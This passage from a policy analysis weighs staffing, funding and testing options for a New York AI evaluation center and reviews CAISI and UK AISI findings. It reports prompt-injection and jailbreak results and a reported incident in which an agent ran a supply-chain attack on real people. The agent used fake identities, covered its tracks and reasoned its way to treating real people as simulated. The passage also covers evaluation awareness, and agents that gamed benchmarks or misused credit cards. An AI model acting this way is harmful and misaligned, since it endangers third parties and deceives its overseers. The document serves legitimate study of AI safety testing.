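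The UK institute has nevertheless hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On its website, it offers recruits an urgent mission, a structure that can "operate like a startup," and priority access to the best models. New York can offer the mission and perhaps the structure, but good engineers who want to work on unreleased models have a better reason to move to London until a developer agrees to share such models with New York's center.

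Even with a bigger budget, CAISI may need exceptions to the usual hiring rules to recruit the specialists it wants. The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

Secondments, in which one employer lends staff to another, are a partial answer. A federal law lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and state governments, or lend people to them, for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. A Binghamton engineer could spend a year learning to run tests at CAISI, or a CAISI tester could help set up the New York team. No such exchange has been announced. Borrowing from AI companies is riskier, because someone who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

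CAISI has also extended its small staff by agreeing in February 2025 to work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that their first joint test, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, came out on October 28, 2026. The government chose the subject, and Scale contributed expertise and capacity in building tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could "easily" do the same in other subjects.

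The partnership shows that a small public body can get a substantial test built without hiring everyone who works on it. But the first test came out 20 months after the agreement, and it isn't clear how much of that time went into DualChem itself. Scale also has a commercial interest in the industry. Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. CAISI still needs enough expert staff to notice if a partner's test is weak or unfair.

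Keeping such staff has been difficult. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days, according to ABC News. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST. The move to the White House that Reuters reported in October would also take three senior officials.

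The move could help CAISI if it brings more money and attention, as some people told ABC News it might. It could also leave CAISI, a small body, without the people who used to organize its tests. It is unclear from the reports whether the three officials will keep doing that work from the White House.

The UK institute's leadership has changed too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In June the institute also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. But it also had a chief scientist, a research director and more than 100 technical staff. It can probably keep its tests running if one leader leaves, which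 a team of ten might not be able to do.

### Whether developers could pay for New York's tests

The RAISE Act is one possible source of regular funding. Under the New York State Senate's text, the Department of Financial Services must charge large frontier developers a share of its direct and indirect operating expenses for "administering the obligations imposed by this article." The charge could clearly pay for the DIGIT employees who receive disclosure statements and review incident reports.

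Fees charged to developers for administering the act probably could not pay for the center's general testing program. The act does not require developers to submit models for testing, so a developer asked to pay for the center's tests could reasonably object that the tests are not part of administering the act.

Work that the center does for DIGIT is a more promising case. If DIGIT hired two of the center's researchers to explain a technical incident report, their fees would look like an ordinary cost of reviewing the report. Paying the center to check a safety framework would be somewhat harder to justify, because the act doesn't expressly tell DIGIT to review frameworks. Paying it to check a developer's claims by testing a model would be harder still, though DIGIT could argue that it can't administer a rule against false statements without sometimes checking whether a statement is true.

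The legislature could fund the testing by adding it to the costs that the charge covers. If eight companies split the hypothetical team's $4.1 million cost equally, each would pay about $510,000, or roughly 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the act's $500 million threshold. The developers would pay for their own tests, as they do when they hire auditors, but could not choose or dismiss the tester. The center would also have an income that did not depend on a donor's continued interest.

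A reasonable objection to such a charge is that developers would have to pay for tests they had no say in, and that a center with guaranteed income might have less reason to make those tests useful. The legislature could reduce that risk by requiring a public budget and a fixed number of reports each year.

### Signs that staffing has failed

The clearest sign would be reports that appear after the developer has replaced the model. Suppose a model goes on sale on September 1 and the center buys access the same day, but its engineers are busy with an earlier test until October 21. The developer releases a successor in December, and the center publishes its report on January 15. The report could still help other testers improve their methods, but its findings about safeguards may no longer apply to any model on sale.

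A report may be late because the center has too few people, or because a developer delayed access or asked for a long review before publication. The center could make the cause clear by giving four dates in each report: when it got the model, when testing began, when testing ended and when it published. In this example, the 50 days between getting the model and starting tests would suggest a shortage of staff or computing time.

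A shortage of engineers would also show in the reports. An understaffed team tends to use published tests, because new ones take months to build. It may give a score without explaining the failures, because nobody had time to read the logs. It may also test every model with the same tools and step limit, even when a newer agent could do much better with a different set-up. These shortcuts usually make a model look less capable than it is, unless its training data included the answers to a published test.

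The center's annual figures could hide the same problem. If it keeps reporting more than 80 affiliated researchers but never says how many people test models full time, probably few do. Advertisements for the same engineering job every few months, or a long gap in reports after one named engineer leaves, would suggest that pay is too low or turnover is high.

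## What the national institutes have tested and found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but its detailed public reports mostly concern Chinese models. UK AISI has published more about American models, including a test before one model's release and another test that went badly wrong.

### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public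 and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and computer security, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1's performance for 35% less on average.

The differences in security were much larger. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it follows them instead of the user's. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents on the leading American models. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, which could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to comply with requests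 it should refuse. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, so their developers can add separate filters to the services that run them. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights gets no such filters unless they add their own. The comparison is still useful to a company choosing a model to build on, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training.

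CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted."

Eric Hartford, a developer known for altering open-weight models so that they refuse less, attacked the report in a blog post, *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), calling it political and complaining that it contained no evidence of back doors, spyware or data theft. He is right that the main findings include no back door, although looking for one is among CAISI's duties. But his complaint does not address the hijacking result, and a model that strangers can easily hijack is a security problem even if its developer meant no harm. The complaint is a better response to Lutnick's conclusion about foreign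 AI in general, which went well beyond a test of three models from one company.

### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI's next major DeepSeek evaluation, published on May 1, 2026, measured how far the newest model, V4 Pro, was behind the best American ones. CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which V4 did well. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes these precautions, which address some of the obvious objections to a government testing a foreign competitor.

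The table gives five of the nine benchmark results and the combined score.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
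| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Combined score | 800 | 1260 | 999 | 749 |

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. It assumes that each model has a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI found the values that best fit the results and converted them to a scale on which each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times (3^2.3) as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

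CAISI then plotted V4 against the best American models' scores over time. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind.

The single ability score hides differences between subjects: V4 was close to the American models in mathematics and science but far behind in computer security. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and a different but reasonable choice of weights would give a different lag. It measured V4's computer security ability with a single benchmark, ran V4 on only some of that benchmark's 285 challenges, and estimated the rest of the score from the statistical model.

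Other estimates of the lag were shorter. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of four months for Chinese open-weight models in general. CAISI has the best explanation for why its estimate differs from DeepSeek's, which is that V4 did worse on private tests than on the public ones DeepSeek had chosen to report. A developer can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to.

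The choice of comparison model mattered most for cost. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on tasks that either model failed. The result reversed the 2025 finding that an American model was cheaper. CAISI's decision to publish it is some evidence that its staff can report results their political superiors would not have chosen.

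### The joint test of Kimi K3, and the missing American reports

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on July 23 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. According to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

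The institutes did not name those American models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison or tell whether Kimi K3 was behind models anyone could buy or ones with restricted access. The assessment was still useful because it was fast. A preliminary figure within days can help a company decide whether to worry about a new model, while a complete report six months later would come too late.

The clearest published American tests of American models are older. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute reported on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 40 public security challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model 35%, a difference of four challenges. In January 2025, the US institute published an experiment in hijacking agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest new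 one, which testers had developed for this model, worked 81% of the time. A low hijacking rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried hard to attack that model, and comparisons between countries' models are fair only if the testers put equal effort into each.

In CAISI's DeepSeek reports, American models appear only for comparison. The agency still tests American models, and its 40 evaluations include unreleased ones, but it tells the public very little about what it finds. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company would not hand over an unreleased model if a competitor could read about it the next day, and some results concern weapons. But neither reason explains why CAISI could not publish a general account of a model's performance a few months after its release.

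### What UK AISI has found about safeguards

The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) combines results from two years of the institute's tests. It covers more than 30 models and leaves most of them unnamed, which lets the institute publish results from confidential tests but means readers can't check a particular company's record. Models from early 2024 succeeded at apprentice-level security tasks about 10% of the time, and models from late 2025 succeeded about 50% of the time.

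The same report covers the institute's search for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a system's safeguards that work on a wide range of dangerous requests instead of just one. The testers had found one in every system they tested, but some systems took much longer than others. Between two models released six months apart, the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, a factor of roughly 40.

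Needing seven hours of expert work would deter most casual misusers, but it is a small obstacle for a well-funded group, and anyone who finds a way past the safeguards can share it with people who have no skill. An outsider starting from nothing would probably need more than seven hours, because the institute's testers had seen inside several companies' safeguards and had practiced on earlier versions.

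### Tests for sabotage

UK AISI also tests what models do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied whether four models would sabotage AI safety research they were supposed to help with. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, though models often refused to do the work. UK AISI later ran similar tests on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage the research, and both refused much less often. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

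These results were mostly reassuring, but the institute cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized they were being tested. A few months later, another model in the Mythos series attacked real people during one of the institute's ordinary hacking tests, which was not designed to detect misbehavior.

### The July 2026 incident

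The institute had set out to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which agents practice breaking in. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, as in human hackers' "capture the flag" contests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes two choices that later proved important. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

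In 10 runs between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one run.

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

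Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Agents in later runs found and used them, so the runs, which the institute had treated as separate tests, were no longer independent.

The maintainer recognized the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment. The institute found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

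The institute's security team noticed the behavior on the morning of July 28, when a general alarm reported data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the behavior had gone on for about three days, because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents during the test.

### What the replays showed

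The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake about who was real. UK AISI investigated this possibility in a set of replays, which *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

A model can handle only so much text at once, so during long agent runs the software periodically has it summarize its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. For the replays, the investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. It already used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the model's guess that they were simulated had become part of its notes. The investigators replaced those words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating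 that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 resumed work from the edited summary, but with another AI model imitating the computers, and nothing could reach the internet.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the rule of thumb for results with no exceptions, the true rate is probably at least 88%. The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary of past work, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The investigators counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and people normally put such an order in the instructions, not in a summary. Even so, an honest mistake about who was real doesn't explain those three runs well.

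The investigators also stopped at the same point and asked the model directly about its situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task with the same information, it attacked anyway. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same inconsistency, though how large it was depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

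When Mythos 5 did conclude that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though ordinary programmers use such files too. In 12% it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although that was the correct year. Every invalid reason the investigators found favored a simulation, the conclusion that would let the task continue. They describe this as "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it reasoned badly, but they lacked the training records to check that explanation.

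A single interview is therefore a poor test of an agent. Mythos 5 would often have given the right answer if a tester had only asked whether it would be wrong to attack this person.

### What the institute and Anthropic concluded about the test

The institute wrote that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. It had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. That error can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

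Anthropic did not blame the institute for its model's conduct. In August it said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The company called this behavior severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic also noted that internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer was.

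The institute and Anthropic exchanged findings but analyzed the incident separately. The institute had a reason to judge its test leniently, and Anthropic had a reason to judge its model leniently, so the institute has also given the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for an independent review.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that a task can be solved as intended. It also looked for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This episode is probably the most useful part of the record for any new testing body, because a well-staffed national institute was running a routine test under commonly used conditions and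 learned what its agents were doing from a network alarm.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra before its release

To find out whether the incident was peculiar to one model on one difficult task, the institute built a new evaluation and first used it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before the model's public release in September 2026. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios written with the help of an AI model. In each, the agent works on a hard security challenge with a stated target, earlier attempts have failed, and the agent appears to have internet access. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, makes up the response to every command, so the agent can't affect anything real. OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-6 Astra without cyber classifiers and let the testers read its full reasoning.

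GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Many runs reached their time limit while the agent was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher figures. But OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behavior in the version customers use.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After the testers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. It is worrying that the model still attacked at all, but the test also shows that such results depend heavily on a sentence a tester might not think to include.

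In 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, the model asked its operator for permission to do something specific. No operator was there, and the software always replied with the same message, which told the model to go on and use its best judgment. In 44% of runs, the model treated that reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was automatic. Many companies run agents unattended with similar automatic replies, so this finding is useful well beyond hacking tests.

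Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the same scenarios on eight models. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for runs in which it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
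| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or out of scope. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model filled the space available for text.

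### How evaluation awareness affects these results

The newer Anthropic models had much lower rates than Mythos 5, which may reflect a real improvement, but they also recognized the purpose of the test far more often, so their low rates may not show how they act in real use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioral test in only 2% of runs. The institute says it cannot tell from its data whether the lower rates come from better training or better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

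Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. An agent that believes its target isn't real has less reason to hold back, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Souly and colleagues don't think this excuses the model, because it often attacked while unsure whether the target was real and broke the rules of the exercise in either case. Some of its evidence was also wrong. It once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

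Models' reasoning sometimes treats real situations as possible simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement that found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal use of a model. At that rate, a company that runs a million agent tasks a week would see about 7,600 cases. The institute therefore recommends that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because the model mistook real people for part of a simulation.

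A clean result is harder to interpret, and no similar rule applies to it, because a model may recognize a test without showing it in its written reasoning. In the 100-scenario test, Mythos 5 almost never mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but when asked afterward what the test was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank concludes that tests before release are still necessary but that control should depend more on monitoring models in use.

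### What developers fixed

The best-documented repairs date from 2025 and concern safeguards. That September, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, CAISI's testers could take control of the agent's session about half the time and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that OpenAI had responded with engineering fixes, enforcement changes and retrained filters.

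Anthropic published a similar account the same month. CAISI and UK AISI had found several ways past its filters, and one was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of the system instead of just blocking that method.

In all these cases, the testers gave a developer a specific problem that it could reproduce and repair, and that no company would want to defend. A finding that a model attacks strangers in 29% of simulated runs gives the developer much less to work with. No engineer can fix it in a day, and the cause may lie in months of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the July incident, announced a deeper analysis of it. Later Anthropic models attacked less, but because of evaluation awareness, nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop came from a repair.

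These accounts come from the developers, who choose which repairs to describe. A company has little reason to publish a weakness it decided not to fix. The institutes could fill this gap by recording what they recommended and what the developer did about it, but they seldom do.

It is even harder to find out whether a test changed a release. The institute finished an early version of its GPT-6 Astra evaluation in time for OpenAI to include the results in the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. The testers' own report, which used a more realistic simulation, came out on September 28. Souly and colleagues do not report whether, after seeing the results, OpenAI altered the model, strengthened its classifiers or considered delaying the release.

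## What a state center can realistically test

Much of what the national institutes have published about closed models came from testing unreleased versions or versions without filters. New York's center has no known arrangement to get such versions, but many useful tests don't need them. The table sorts the main candidate tests by whose permission the center would need before starting.

| Permission needed from | Test | Skill | Cost | Main legal risk |
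|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Inspecting and retraining open-weight models | Engineers who have retrained large models | Staff and a share of Empire AI | License terms; theft of a version that no longer refuses |
| Nobody | Testing public products and developers' published claims | Test design, log reading, subject knowledge | A few thousand dollars in fees for a modest test | Breaking terms of service; exposing real people's data |
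| Nobody | Developing measurement and verification methods | Statistics, formal verification | Mostly salaries | Little |
| The developer | Testing models before release | Full-time evaluation engineers | Staff and secure computers | Breach of confidentiality |
| The developer | Testing with safeguards reduced | The same, plus specialists in the risk | Much higher if people must do laboratory work | Mishandling dangerous output |
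| The federal government | Tests that use classified weapons knowledge | Weapons specialists with clearances | Secure rooms and computers | Criminal penalties for disclosure |
| The federal government | Following up findings that bear on national security | Security specialists with a secure way to report | Making the finding may be cheap | Export controls and secrecy laws |

### Tests that need nobody's permission

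#### Open-weight models

The center can download an open-weight model the day it is released, but a high score on dangerous questions means little by itself. Suppose a new model correctly answers 70% of hard virology questions. That would be alarming if last year's best downloadable model scored 30%, but much less so if that model scored 68% and students with a search engine scored 60%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each release with existing tools and with closed models, which most current evaluations don't do systematically. It would give the most intensive testing to a model that beat the best closed ones and a light check to one far behind them.

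Some open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. OpenAI assessed its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on biology questions about troubleshooting and practical know-how, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The center should also try retraining each model to be as harmful as possible, because some of the people who download it may do the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of worst-case test as a priority, but recommends doing it before release. A state center will usually get the model afterward, when nobody can recall the copies. Health officials and the companies that sell synthetic DNA could still use the results to learn what to prepare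 for, and a bad result might make the developer more careful next time.

Downloaded files also don't change, whereas a developer can alter a closed model at any time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends testing fixed versions with attacks that others can reproduce. If two laboratories then get different scores, they can look for the reason in their methods.

#### Public products

The center can test public products through ordinary accounts. For a privacy test, the team might invent 50 people and put their records in mailboxes that an AI assistant can read. It would then give the assistant jobs such as arranging a delivery, which requires an address but not a medical diagnosis. Each invented diagnosis would contain a unique phrase, so the team could search for that phrase in everything the assistant sent. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) describes a related test, in which researchers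 used automated browsing to audit how AI assistants in the Chrome browser track and profile their users.

A test of manipulation could be just as simple. The team hides an instruction on a web page it owns, telling any shopping agent that reads the page to add a pencil to the order, and counts how many pencils the agents add. The instruction should be harmless and the accounts should belong to the center, so that nobody outside the test loses money or privacy. The team should still ask the developer for written permission, because some terms of service forbid even a harmless test like this.

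Universities have already found serious problems in public products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on medical questions, in January 2026. On February 23, researchers at a New York City medical school published the first independent safety evaluation of the product, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They tested it on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions, and collected 960 responses.

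*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the product understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognized strokes, but told some patients on the verge of respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, the odds that its advice would change were almost 12 times as high when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Its crisis messages appeared more often when suicidal users had not described a method than when they had.

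Reading an agent's logs can reveal behavior that nobody has disclosed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes a Princeton project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The researchers used a language model to help read the logs and found previously unreported behavior. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards while booking flights.

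*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured 15 models on qualities such as whether an agent behaves the same way twice and whether it fails predictably. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A state agency that wants an AI agent to process benefit applications would find reliability tests like these more useful than another test of the hardest problem a model can solve.

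#### Published claims

From January 2027, the RAISE Act will give the center a steady supply of claims to check, in developers' frameworks and transparency reports. With an ordinary account, the center can check a developer's claim that its model refuses to help with poisons, but not whether the developer guards the model's weights properly. Before planning any tests, the team should separate the claims it can check from those it can't. It should also make sure it tests the model version each claim describes.

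*SpecEval* (2025) automates such checks by comparing models' behavior with the rules their own developers have published. Even the highest-scoring models it tested did not fully comply. Many such rules call for judgment, so the result depends partly on the grader. If the center used an AI model to grade thousands of answers, people would have to check a sample of the grades.

#### Better methods

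The center's researchers may be best equipped to improve the tests themselves. The Singapore Consensus calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and researchers can look inside open-weight models for signs of that recognition.

A state center could also check results that AI systems produce. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why some are much easier to check than others. If a model finds an attack that recovers secret keys within hours, anyone can run the code and see whether it works. If it finds a way to make a known attack somewhat faster, a computer may be able to check the proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. New York plans to recruit specialists in formal verification, who could do this work without access to any developer's model.

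### How many runs a test needs

If the center gives one AI assistant 300 different jobs in the privacy test and finds no leaks, it can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%, by the 3/n rule of thumb. The rule comes from (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent runs if the true rate is p.

Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To support a claim of "below 0.1%," the center would need 3,000 runs without a leak.

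A single leak in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The center would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further leaks, to get back below 1%. A product with a true leak rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of a clean result in 300 runs, so a good product can also fail by bad luck. The team should decide in advance how many runs to do and how to treat a single leak. If it keeps testing until the figure looks good, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

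Comparing two products usually takes more runs. If one assistant leaks in 5% of jobs and another in 8%, the number of runs needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. 7.84 × 0.1211 / 0.0009 comes to about 1,050 runs per model, or 2,100 in all. With 300 runs per model, the center would detect the difference about a third of the time.

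At the Princeton project's average cost per run, 2,100 runs would cost about $3,900. At $40 a run, the price assumed earlier for harder security tasks, they would cost $84,000. The center can easily afford the cheaper test, but it should consider carefully whether detecting a difference of three percentage points is worth $84,000.

Published comparisons often have far fewer runs. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported how three chatbots handled questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 4.1 eleven times. The difference among the three was statistically significant. But if the ChatGPT and Gemini results are treated as separate samples, their difference of eight percentage points has a margin of error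 of almost 13 points, so the comparison can't reliably rank those two.

#### Why ten similar prompts are not ten tests

These formulas assume that runs are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Similar prompts break that assumption. Suppose the center's 300 runs consisted of 30 jobs, each worded ten ways. An assistant that leaks a diagnosis whenever it fills in an insurance form will probably do so for all ten wordings. If none of the 30 jobs involves an insurance form, the center won't find the flaw in any of its 300 runs.

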